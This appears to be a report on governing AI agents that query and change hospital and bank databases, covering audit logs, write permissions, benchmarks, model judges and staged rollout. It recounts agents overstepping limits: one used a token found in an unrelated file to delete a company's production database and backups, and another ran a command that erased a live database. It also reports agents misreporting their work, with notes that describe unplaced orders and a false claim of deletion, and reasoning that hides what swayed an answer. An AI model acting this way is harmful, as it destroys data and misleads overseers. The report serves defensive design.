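The query an agent ran is better evidence of where its answer came from than the reasoning many models write out before they answer, because the database executes only the query. In the loan example, the agent might have written "I added up the balances of all the customer's loans." That is a sensible plan, and the agent may have written the query to carry it out, but the query that returned 30,000 did something else.

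The written reasoning may not reliably show how the model chose its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a particular option is correct, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when it changes the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason often acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time. A loan officer who types "this looks like a refusal to me" could influence an agent in the same way, and the agent's notes might not mention it.

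That figure is not a reliable estimate for database work, because the experiments used planted hints and models that are now old. *Lie to Me* (2026) also reviews evidence that the results vary with the model and the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. A database agent often needs it, because it has to find the right tables before it can write a query. Its notes may therefore be more informative than the hint experiments suggest.

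It makes sense to save the agent's notes and use them as leads. If the agent wrote that "annual" meant the calendar year, the auditor knows to check the dates in the query. An explanation requested months later is much less useful because the model has no memory of the original run. It can only read the log, as the auditor can, and suggest a plausible reason.

### How much to keep, and for how long

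Saving every result in full creates a second copy of much of the database. The alternative is to save a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the data. Any change in the data produces a different code, so an auditor can use the fingerprint to confirm that a copy of the result is genuine. But nobody can recover the result from the fingerprint if all the copies are gone.

Kühlewind and Birkholz prefer to record fingerprints of the data that agents retrieve and store the content elsewhere under tighter control. But a plain fingerprint of a short value gives little privacy, because a computer could fingerprint every whole-number debt up to a million in about a second and see which one matches. The program can prevent this by mixing a secret value into the data before fingerprinting it.

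For a contested loan, the full result is small and worth keeping. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* describes an audit profile for health systems that requires the log to show whose records each user has accessed and who has accessed each patient's record. A hospital therefore needs to save at least the patient numbers in each result, not just a fingerprint. If the agent only counts patients, the query and the total are enough, since the total doesn't reveal anything about an individual unless the group is very small.

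Retention should depend on how long people have to contest a decision. American lenders must keep the rest of a credit file for 25 months, so it would be sensible to keep the query and its result for as long, and not to delete them while a dispute is open. The bank can delete the rest of the conversation sooner. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave retention periods to later guidance.

### Protecting the log

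Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection against alteration:

| Protection | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Anyone who can write to the log can change it unnoticed |
| Append-only | Users can add entries but not delete or reorder them | An administrator who gets around the restriction may leave no trace |
| Chained fingerprints | A change to one entry breaks the links after it | Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate the chain |
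| Digital signatures | Outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system | Someone with the signing key can sign false entries |

In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. If *e*ₙ is entry number *n* and *H* is the function that calculates fingerprints, then

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

If someone changes 30,000 to 15,000 in entry 50, that entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 51. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later fingerprint. A bank can make that recalculation detectable by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day.

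These protections don't slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that checks each of an agent's actions before it runs and writes signed, chained records. Aegis typically added 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a language model takes seconds to respond. But it recorded only the agent that acted and its session, not the full chain of people and agents behind the action.

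A log protected against alteration can still be false if a faulty agent wrote it, so the agent shouldn't write its own log. The surrounding program can record the question and the answer, while the database independently records the queries it receives. Reviewers can then compare the two logs. A query in the database's log with no matching request means that something reached the data by another route.

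The log also needs access limits. A nurse who could read it might find a neighbour's test results that the database had withheld, and so might the agent if it could query the log. Even an unanswered question can be sensitive, such as "Does Ms Costa have hepatitis C?" Only a small group outside the team that runs the agent should be able to read the log, and the system should record each time they do.

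Employees also have an interest in privacy. Flanagan asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. When an agent acts for a loan officer, an identifier that links its actions across systems also lets someone follow the officer's entire working day.

### What reviewers look for

Reviewers need both random samples and targeted searches. A random sample is good for finding common faults, such as answers that misdescribe query results, but it will usually miss rare misconduct. If one request in 1,000 is improper, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of containing at least one improper request.

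Targeted searches look for warning signs:

- A user asks about a patient who is not in their care, or a customer who has not applied for a loan.
- The user and the patient share a surname, an address or an employer.
- One request returns far more people than the question requires.
- The agent tries several other queries after the database refuses one.
- Two counts differ by exactly one person, which may reveal that person's diagnosis.

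The best-known sign of improper access is that the user has no link to the patient. It produces many false alarms, because staff cover for colleagues and give second opinions. Suppose hospital staff open 100,000 records a day, 20 of them improperly. A rule that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or 56 for each improper access it catches. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* studied ways to detect unusual access automatically, but used simulated logs, so it can't show how many false alarms a real hospital would face.

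A hospital can reduce the number by asking users for a reason when the system finds no link to the patient. Asking every time would probably backfire, because users could get into the habit of typing meaningless reasons. NIST warns of a similar problem with approval requests, where people who receive too many learn to click "allow" without thinking.

### Whether logging prevents harm

Logs clearly help people establish what happened. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains that, in malpractice cases, logs can show whether a clinician saw an important note immediately or hours later. The evidence that logs prevent harm is much weaker.

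Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large American academic medical centre. A monitoring system had caught them opening records improperly in the first seven months of 2018. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them on the night of the access and sent nothing to the other 225. Four of those who got the email (2%) opened records improperly again, compared with 90 of those who didn't (40%).

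The system logged both groups the same way, so logging alone did not stop the second group. They made 326 further improper accesses, 313 of them to the same patient's record as before. The prompt warning seems to explain the difference between the groups. The trial took place at one hospital, and one of its three authors worked for Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software. It also covered only accesses that the system flagged, so it can't show how many improper accesses the system missed.

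Studies of deterrence add little. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed staff at one medical centre in Taiwan and found that the certainty of punishment had less effect on their intention to comply with the privacy policy when they felt more closely monitored. Intentions may differ from behaviour, and the sample may not represent even that centre's staff. For agents, Ojewale and colleagues base their case for audit trails on hypothetical scenarios and a working prototype rather than a measured reduction in harm.

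A hospital can measure part of this itself. It could create fictitious patients, have a few employees ask the agent about them without a valid reason, and record how many of these requests the reviewers find and how quickly.

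## Deciding whether the agent may change records

A hospital or bank should decide separately whether its agent may write to the database, because a wrong change is harder to contain than a wrong answer. Current evidence supports letting agents draft medical orders but not place them alone. In a May 2026 test based on real cases, the best model completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt and 28% in all three attempts. Human approval helps only if the approver sees the records behind a change. Technical limits are still necessary. In 2026, agents erased two developers' databases.

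### How a wrong change spreads

An agent's mistake can do more harm when it changes a record than when it answers a question. Suppose a doctor asks for a patient's metoprolol dose and the agent answers 250 mg instead of 25 mg. Only that doctor sees the wrong number, and may notice the error. If the agent instead writes 250 mg into the medication list, the pharmacy may prepare that dose, a nurse may give it, and another doctor may assume it is the patient's usual dose, even though they all read the record correctly. Correcting the record later doesn't undo a dose the patient has already received.

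If a bank's agent wrongly marks a loan as repaid, other programs may stop collecting instalments, release the collateral and notify a credit bureau. The bank then has to find and reverse each of these steps. Retrying is also riskier when an agent can change records, because an agent that isn't sure whether a payment went through could pay twice by trying again, while rerunning a query that only reads records is safe.

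### Four levels of permission

An organisation can choose among four levels, shown here for a customer's phone number:

| Level | What the agent does | What a person does | Who can write to the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| No writing | Reports that the number looks out of date | Makes any change | The person |
| Drafting | Fills in a form with the new number | Checks and submits the form | The person |
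| Writing after approval | Prepares the change and makes it once approved | Approves or rejects it | The agent's program |
| Writing alone | Changes the number within set limits | Reviews a log later | The agent's program |

Users click a button whether the agent only drafts changes or submits them for approval, but an agent that only drafts can keep a read-only account. Approval requires an account that can write, so a fault in the program could let a change through before anyone approves it. A hospital can reduce this risk by giving the write password to a separate approval program that the agent can't control.

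### Tests of agents that place orders

MedAgentBench, released in 2025, tests agents on a simulated hospital record system. It has 300 tasks written by physicians, with records for about 100 patients. Agents read and write the records through FHIR, a standard format and interface for health data. Half of the ten task types can involve changing the records, such as by recording a measurement, requesting a referral, or ordering potassium if the patient's level is low.

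MedAgentBench never carries out the record changes that agents request. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Patient, Different Order* that the benchmark's creators wanted to avoid restarting the record server, which takes about 90 seconds. When an agent submits an order, the benchmark checks only that the text is in a readable format, then returns a success message. It grades the order from the transcript. A revised agent using GPT-4.1 reached 91% on this benchmark, but that score doesn't measure how a real server would have handled its orders.

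Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to two addresses on the benchmark's own server, which created the order at one address and rejected it at the other. An agent that used the wrong address during the benchmark would still have received a success message.

Their main experiment, published in September 2026, tested whether an agent places the same order each time it gets the same task. They took 50 tasks that could involve a change and ran each five times with two small models. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's output. The table counts only tasks in which the agent placed an order in at least one run:

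| Model and temperature | Tasks with an order | Orders differed between runs | Order missing from some runs | Code, dose or recorded value differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | 21 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 43 | 43 | 26 | 28 |

Some differences between runs were minor, such as another spelling of the same procedure, but others would have changed the patient's care. In three of Qwen's tasks, the agent placed a referral in four of five runs. In the remaining run, it wrote the order in an unreadable format and repeated the mistake when it tried again.

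The benchmark's score did not capture many of these differences. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at the higher temperature, the agent failed all five runs but placed different orders from run to run. A missing referral and a wrong dose can each count as one failure, though they call for different safeguards.

The models passed only 18% to 31% of their runs, and neither changed the substance of an order on any task it passed all five times, so the study doesn't show that a good agent would be this inconsistent. But a hospital can't rely on setting the temperature to zero for consistent output. When the researchers' server was also handling other requests, the output at that setting still varied in four of twelve tests. The researchers did not test whether orders changed.

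*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on harder work and applied the models' changes to the records. The benchmark has 100 tasks based on real cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford asked a specialist for advice. Each task has its own record server, so the graders can check which orders exist at the end. An agent typically has to search years of records, choose a treatment, place the orders and write a note, which takes about 27 steps. It completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

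| Model | Completed on one attempt | Completed on all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 19% | 6% |

About 40% of GPT-5.5's successful attempts were on tasks that it failed at least once.

Liu and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found few outright wrong conclusions. More often, the agent left out something the graders required, such as a monitoring plan, so these figures do not mean that more than half of the orders were dangerous. Language models graded some of the checkpoints, and newer agents may do better.

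At the checkpoints for placing orders, both models most often failed by describing the right action in the note without creating the order. A doctor who read the note would believe the patient was about to get a test that nobody had ordered. For any agent that changes records, the program should therefore read the record back after each reported change and compare it with what the agent reported.

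### Whether a second model can catch unsafe changes

A hospital might use another model to check each order. Ghafouri tested six models as judges in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (November 2026). She took 193 correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check.

The judges assessed the faulty copies and the originals separately. Ghafouri's main measure is the share of faulty copies flagged minus the share of matching originals flagged. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. These are the average results when she told the judges to examine each step:

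| What the judge saw | Score when the error left the final answer unchanged | Score when it changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data returned from the records | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Showing judges the data from the records made a large difference. Showing them the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value. Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch, even when judges had all the evidence. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a faulty run, and nine mentioned the contradiction with the record but still called the run safe.

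A program with fixed rules caught different errors from the judges. It found every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong medical codes, because it checked only for violations of its rules. Alone it caught 71% of the faults, compared with 87% for a majority of the judges. Together they caught 97%. Ghafouri had used the same program to select the correct runs, so the experiment can't measure how often it would raise false alarms on other correct runs.

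Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of orders were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, failed to flag four of the nine tenfold overdoses. The judges also tended to miss the same errors, so combining all six raised the score only from 0.81 to about 0.85. A model judge can help decide which orders need a closer look, but these results don't justify letting it approve orders on its own.

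### What human approval requires

People can also defer too readily to a machine, though Ghafouri did not test them. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

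Those rates don't apply to database changes, because comparing an old dose with a new one may be easier than reading a mammogram. But they show that even an expert approver can be misled by a wrong suggestion stated confidently.

The approval screen can also help reviewers catch errors by showing the records behind a proposed change. Suppose a bank's agent proposes cutting customer 417's credit limit because the customer owes 30,000. If the screen also lists the customer's two loans, of 10,000 and 5,000, the officer reviewing the proposal can see that the total is wrong.

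An approver needs to see at least:

- the person's name and a second identifier, such as a date of birth
- the current value and the proposed one
- the records that justify the change, with their dates
- the number of rows that will change
- what will happen next, such as a payment or a message to the pharmacy
- whether and how someone can undo it.

The approval must apply only to the exact change shown on the screen. If the agent edits the command afterwards, or someone else updates the record, the program should require a new approval.

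A hospital can test how well approvers catch errors by adding deliberate errors to the queue, as long as the program blocks these test changes even if someone approves them. If an agent is wrong in 2% of its proposals and approvers catch 80% of the errors, 0.4% of proposals still lead to wrong changes. Lowering that to 0.1% would require approvers to catch 95% of the errors. They are unlikely to do so if they handle hundreds of requests a day, so a hospital should require approval only for changes that need it.

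### PocketOS and the password in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of the company's database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). On April 24, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when its login details failed. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

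The agent searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. The agent used the token to send one command, which took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it.

Railway's system had no confirmation step. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user requested them. That rule did not prevent the agent from sending a destructive command to another service.

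Railway gives its side in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but deletion commands sent directly by programs took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee had already explained this gap to another customer, who lost a volume on April 13, and said that such deletions were permanent.

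Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the website didn't make the choice clear. Either way, a token limited to the test environment would have prevented the loss.

Crane restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane helped rebuild the bookings from payment histories and emails. Railway then recovered all the data from separate copies it keeps for disasters, two days after the deletion according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to commands from programs too.

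### The live database that Claude Opus 5 used as a test copy

The other deletion happened on July 28, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detail, drawing on the developer's post.

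The agent was using Prisma, a database management tool that compared two versions of a database's structure using a "shadow database", a disposable copy that it erased at the start of each run. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma erased all 22 tables, including the users and their reviews, and began rebuilding them from an outdated description that lacked two of them. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done.

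The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. The agent had no separate test database or restricted account, and it did not have to ask before running a dangerous command.

Approval might not have prevented this deletion, because the command, `prisma migrate diff`, sounds like a harmless comparison and the danger was in one address. A list of forbidden commands could also have missed it. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* announced that agents would be blocked from running a different command, `prisma migrate reset`, without explicit permission. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that warnings don't work because agents look for ways around them. Madden leads engineering at Prisma and is promoting a new version, but removing the shadow database, as that version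 does, would have prevented this accident.

### What a hospital or bank can learn from the deletions

Both agents were writing software, which can require permission to restructure or delete tables. An agent that updates appointments or credit limits never needs that permission, so a hospital or bank can prevent this kind of accident by withholding the permission. The institution should also remove other passwords from any computer the agent can search, because PocketOS had not meant to give its agent access to the live database.

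In a hospital, the agent's most likely error would be smaller than emptying the database, and harder to notice. An empty database is obvious within minutes, whereas a wrong dose in one patient's record looks like any other entry. Backups offer little protection against a wrong dose because nobody knows that the record needs restoring, and replacing the entire database with last week's copy would erase a week of correct entries.

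An agent's own report of damage to a database isn't reliable evidence. A user of the coding tool Replit told Fortune (2025) that its agent had wrongly said it had deleted his database, and that he should have challenged the statement. Staff should inspect the database itself before they start to repair it.

### Limits that the software can enforce

An agent that writes should use a different account from the one it reads with. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can restrict the writing account to one column:

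```sql
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, phone), UPDATE (phone)
ON customers TO agent_writer;
```

If the agent's database account only has permission to update the phone number column, the agent can't change a balance or delete a customer. It could still change every phone number in the table, so the program also needs to limit how many rows each request can affect.

A transaction makes this possible. It groups commands so that the database either applies all of them or none, and other users normally don't see the changes until the program commits them. Here the program, not the model, decides whether to commit:

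```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE customers
SET phone = '555-0142'
WHERE customer_id = 417
  AND phone = '555-0199';
-- The program checks that exactly one row changed.
COMMIT;
```

If the update affects 400 rows, the program sends `ROLLBACK` instead of `COMMIT` and the database discards the change. If someone corrected the number while the agent's request was waiting for approval, the condition on the old number matches no row, so the outdated approval changes nothing.

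A rollback can undo changes only inside the database, and only before the commit. It can't recall a payment or message that the agent has sent to another system. The program should therefore hold both until after the commit, and give each payment a unique number so that the receiving system can reject duplicates.

Madden describes a simpler check that rejects any update or deletion without a `WHERE` condition. That catches a common mistake, but a condition that matches every row would still pass, so a limit on the number of rows affected is safer.

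An agent that can change amounts needs a limit on the total as well as on each change. An agent that can issue refunds of up to 50 could still issue a thousand of them. If the bank also limits refunds to 2,000 a day and reviews them weekly, the agent can wrongly pay out at most 14,000 before the review. Doses need both a minimum and a maximum, since a dose ten times too small can also harm a patient.

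Delays give people time to notice an error. Railway delays deletions for two days, and a bank could similarly hold an agent's payments to new recipients for one day. The delay is useful only if someone is notified and can cancel the payment. Delays are unsuitable for urgent treatment, where waiting may do more harm than the error.

The agent's accounts must not be able to delete or overwrite the backups. Railway's documentation distinguishes snapshots, which restore the database to fixed times, from point-in-time recovery, which uses a separately stored log of changes to restore it to any moment the log covers. A hospital that relies only on nightly snapshots could lose almost a day of entries.

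A provider's emergency copies may not cover every kind of loss. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables with an SQL command asked for the same data recovery that PocketOS had received. The reply was that the cases were very different, because PocketOS had lost an entire storage volume. A hospital should practise restoring its data after both kinds of deletion. It should also save the old value of every field the agent changes, so that staff can reverse one error without restoring the whole database.

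### Choosing a level for each kind of change

The right level depends on what other people and systems do with the changed value, and not just on how simple the change looks. A phone number seems harmless, but a bank may send security codes to it, so a wrong number could give a stranger access to the account. An organisation might begin with these levels:

| Change | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
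| Mark a loan document as received | Writing alone, one file per request | Staff can check it against the document and reverse it, provided it doesn't release the loan |
| Change a customer's phone number | Writing after approval | The bank uses the number to confirm the customer's identity |
| Order a drug | Drafting | The patient may receive it before anyone finds the error |
| Delete a table | No writing | The agent's work never requires it |

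Before an agent changes records on its own, the organisation should test it by letting it make changes in a copy of the database. The testers should compare the entire copy before and after each task, because an agent can make the requested change correctly but also alter something else. They should also repeat each task, as they do with questions.

An agent that makes more changes needs to pass a stricter test. After 300 different test changes without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. That might be acceptable for an agent that marks ten documents a day as received, since it would make about one error every ten days. If the same agent marked 1,000 documents a day, it could make ten errors daily, and staff would have to find them among 990 correct entries.

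## How hospitals and banks set and revise their limits

Hospitals and banks have to choose the limits described so far and revise them when the agent, the data or the users change. Stanford and Duke have published detailed accounts of how they did this for assistants that read patient records. Both began with small groups and widened access over many months. Banks have published less. National Australia Bank, for example, gave no accuracy figure when it announced an agent that queries its data. Voluntary guidance doesn't include an error rate, so each organisation has to write its own conditions for releasing and withdrawing an agent.

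### Who decides, and in what order

The owner of the use, such as a head of nursing or of consumer lending, is accountable for the results. This person first writes down which questions the agent will answer and what people will do with the answers. The data owner, who is responsible for the tables, then decides which ones the work requires. Privacy and security staff check how the agent reaches the data, what it logs and what it sends to suppliers.

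Clinical or credit risk staff set the penalty for a wrong answer and the test the agent must pass. Reviewers who did not build the agent then check the test and try to break the limits, and a senior manager approves the agent for a named group of users.

Before launch, the organisation also names someone on every shift who can switch the agent off without asking its owner. Switching it back on should require the reviewers' agreement, since the owner may be in a hurry to resume.

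An approval can become outdated without anyone noticing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a written profile for each agent a bank uses. The profile names the owner, the permitted and prohibited actions, the controls, and the changes that void the approval, such as a new model or wider access. A bank can state these facts itself, test them, or have an outside assessor test them. Each profile covers one installation rather than a product, because the same software is riskier with a live password than in a test environment. The proposal is a working draft, and its first author is a former acting head of the OCC.

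Approving each agent individually is hard at some banks. Hsu and colleagues cite BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform. They recommend that the software on such platforms apply limits to every agent, so that no employee can build one with wider access. If those limits fail, every agent on the platform loses its approval.

### Stanford's and Duke's record assistants

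*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's ChatEHR, a chat window inside the patient's record. The user chooses a date range and the types of data, then asks questions about that one patient. Software fetches the record and the model reads it, so ChatEHR has less freedom than an agent that writes its own queries. Seven separate automations do fixed jobs on groups of patients, such as finding those who could transfer to another site.

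Stanford tested the chat window with 15 users in January 2025 and had 150 by June. In July, the team compared the claims in 447 summaries with the patients' records. The average summary contained 2.49 unsupported claims. Of these, 0.74 had no basis in the record and 1.75 contradicted it, for example by giving a wrong laboratory value. The hospital's executives saw the pilot's findings in August and approved a wider release. From September 9, about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians could use ChatEHR after watching a training video.

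The error rate hardly changed after the release. The 719 summaries from the first three months averaged 2.33 unsupported claims, though half had one or none. Stanford therefore accepted about two such errors per summary. That may be reasonable when a doctor uses the summary to decide which documents to open, but not when the doctor relies on it alone. The paper gives no maximum error rate that the pilot had to meet. By July 2026 ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users, according to the website of Stanford's Shah Lab.

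Duke's assistant, Scout, searches a single patient's record in several steps and links each claim in its answer to the source. It keeps no memory between tasks and does not diagnose or recommend treatment. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Duke first ran a randomised trial, from September to December 2025. Clinicians finished tasks 38% faster with Scout, and their work met the trial's standard for being no less accurate than work done without it. Reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims and found none invented.

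Another 213 staff tried Scout during those months. Duke's security office then spent January to April 2026 reviewing it. Testers tried to get data about other patients and failed, but found other weaknesses. An early version relied entirely on the main record system to decide which patients a user could see, and nobody could independently verify Scout's logs. Duke fixed these problems. The security office approved Scout on April 3, and the compliance office and a committee for clinical software had confirmed the decision by April 27. On July 9 Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts. Account holders had to take an 11-minute course before using it.

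During testing in April, clinicians evaluating discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread written doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke told the model to copy medication details word for word and banned dose calculations, first in that task and later for all users.

In May, the team found that Scout's search could fail midway and leave the model to answer without evidence. Scout now checks for evidence immediately before it writes the answer. Yeh and colleagues do not have a complete record of incidents, so they cannot say how often Scout has been wrong in daily use.

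### What financial institutions publish

Kensho, which supplies financial data, has published more than the banks discussed here. Its agent has a read-only connection with row-level limits. Sehanobish and colleagues add that a program rejects any query that uses data outside the user's rights, contains a command that changes data, or scans a table without a `WHERE` condition. It also rejects joins that multiply rows beyond a set limit. The join check might not stop the faulty loan query, which turned two loans into only four rows. Kensho reports the agent's accuracy but not the accuracy it required before release.

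National Australia Bank (NAB) has introduced Genie, a Databricks tool that turns questions into SQL. NAB's *Faster access to data across the bank* (2026) says the bank gave it to analysts first and is now testing it with other staff. Genie works under the bank's existing permissions and saves two to four days of development per project. iTnews' *NAB taps Databricks' Genie AI tools to derive more value* adds that analysts can use prepared collections of data to answer one-off requests. Starting with analysts makes sense because they can read the SQL. But the bank's announcement does not give test results or an error rate, or specify which data are off limits.

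The Singaporean bank DBS uses agents for a task closer to a lending decision. The agents draw on annual reports, industry research and the bank's own records to draft credit memos, which managers use to assess corporate borrowers. The managers then revise the draft and add what they know about the client, according to Rojan (2026). finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reports that the bank expanded access to the agents from 150 employees to about 1,500, and that the agents perform more than 70 tasks.

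A bank has good reason to keep some limits private, since a list of blocked commands could help an attacker. Publishing an error rate would help an attacker much less, and would let customers and other banks judge whether the limits work.

### What voluntary guidance adds

Three sets of guidance largely overlap but differ in how directly they address agents. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The two organizations ask hospitals to set up AI governance, protect patient data, test tools locally, monitor them according to risk, report safety incidents and train staff. Their guidance treats AI tools as one broad group and sets no separate limits for agents.

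FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, discusses agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or take steps that are hard to trace. The report creates no new legal duties, but in it FINRA suggests that firms monitor what agents can access, decide where a person must approve an action, and log and restrict what agents do.

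In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on the risks of AI, including agents. The draft would have financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI, assess each use by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it, and control it from development to retirement. The draft may have changed, so a bank would need to check the current text before adopting these terms. Hsu and colleagues describe the authority's SAFR framework as more prescriptive about controls on running agents than their own proposal.

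FINRA's list is the most useful of the three for designing an agent's controls, and a hospital could use it too, though the Joint Commission's guidance is more useful for deciding who in the hospital should be involved. None of the three sets a limit on wrong answers.

### Releasing an agent in stages

An organisation can limit the harm from an undiscovered fault by giving the agent more users only as evidence accumulates. It should write down the conditions before each stage begins, because people who have spent months on a project may otherwise talk themselves into accepting a poor result. A plan could look like this:

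| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past questions | The agent answers old requests, and nobody uses the results | It passes the acceptance test under each role's permissions | If it fails, developers revise it and use new test questions |
| Silent running | The agent answers live questions, but only reviewers see its answers | Reviewers check 300 answers and the error rate is within the limit | Errors exceed the limit, or the agent reads forbidden data |
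| Small group | About 20 trained users see the answers and their sources | Users catch at least nine in ten planted errors | Errors exceed the limit, or users stop opening the sources |
| Wider use | Departments join one at a time | The agent passes a test with each new department's questions | The same conditions apply, and a new model requires a retest |

Silent running can expose problems that tests on old questions miss, such as a delayed feed of laboratory results or a new ward that the permissions don't cover. Staff still get their answers in the usual way, so a mistake does no direct harm. Reviewers need to record when each answer was produced, since a nurse and an agent looking up the same patient ten minutes apart may get different answers that are both correct. This stage can't show whether users will trust the agent too much, because they never see it. Duke's trial provided better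 evidence of that, since clinicians did real tasks with and without the tool.

Duke has set conditions for prompts that staff save and share. Anyone can write a prompt for personal use but must check every result. To share it with up to about five people, the author must show more than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least five patients' cases. Sharing it with 6 to 20 people requires at least 30 evaluated runs. Use across the health system requires central approval and continuing automated checks. By August 2026, staff had used 752 saved prompts, only two of which had central approval.

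These tests are short. If reviewers mark each of five cases as pass or fail, the prompt must pass all five, because four would be only 80%. Yet five passes are compatible with a true success rate of 55%. Thirty passes would support a rate of about 90%. Having few users limits the damage from a bad prompt, but it doesn't protect the patients whose records those users ask about. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

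The rule for withdrawing an agent also has to allow for chance. Suppose a hospital accepts an error rate of up to 10% for ward lookups, and reviewers check 100 answers a month. If the hospital withdrew the agent after five errors in a month, it would withdraw an agent with a 5% error rate in 56% of months. If it waited for ten errors, it would withdraw that agent in only 3% of months, and would still withdraw one with a 15% error rate in 94% of months. Some errors, such as an answer containing another patient's data, are serious enough that the hospital should switch the agent off after a single case.

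### Testing each change after launch

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to a consultation and drafts changes to the patient's record. Its maker, Canvas Medical, requires each new version to pass an experiment before release. Twenty clinicians wrote scoring guides for 823 cases, and the team compared seven versions of the agent on those cases.

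The median score stayed at 83 to 84% through three rounds of work on the agent's prompts and structure. It rose to about 95% when the team switched to newer language models, but a quarter of the notes still scored roughly 80% or lower. Each version cost about $3,600 to test, and the clinicians spent 919 hours on the scoring guides and related work.

The share of comments from Hyperscribe's users that reported errors also fell, from 79% to 30% over three months. But there were only 107 comments, and dissatisfied users may have stopped writing. At Stanford, only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback, so users' silence is weak evidence that the answers are right.

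### Monitoring answers without a reference query

After launch, users ask questions for which no expert has written a reference query. Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, propose a way to score these answers. A language model reads the user's question, the agent's reworded version of it and the SQL. It compares the conditions in the question with those in the query, then judges whether the query as a whole is correct. The score is

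10 × (*F* + *V* + *B*) × *C*.

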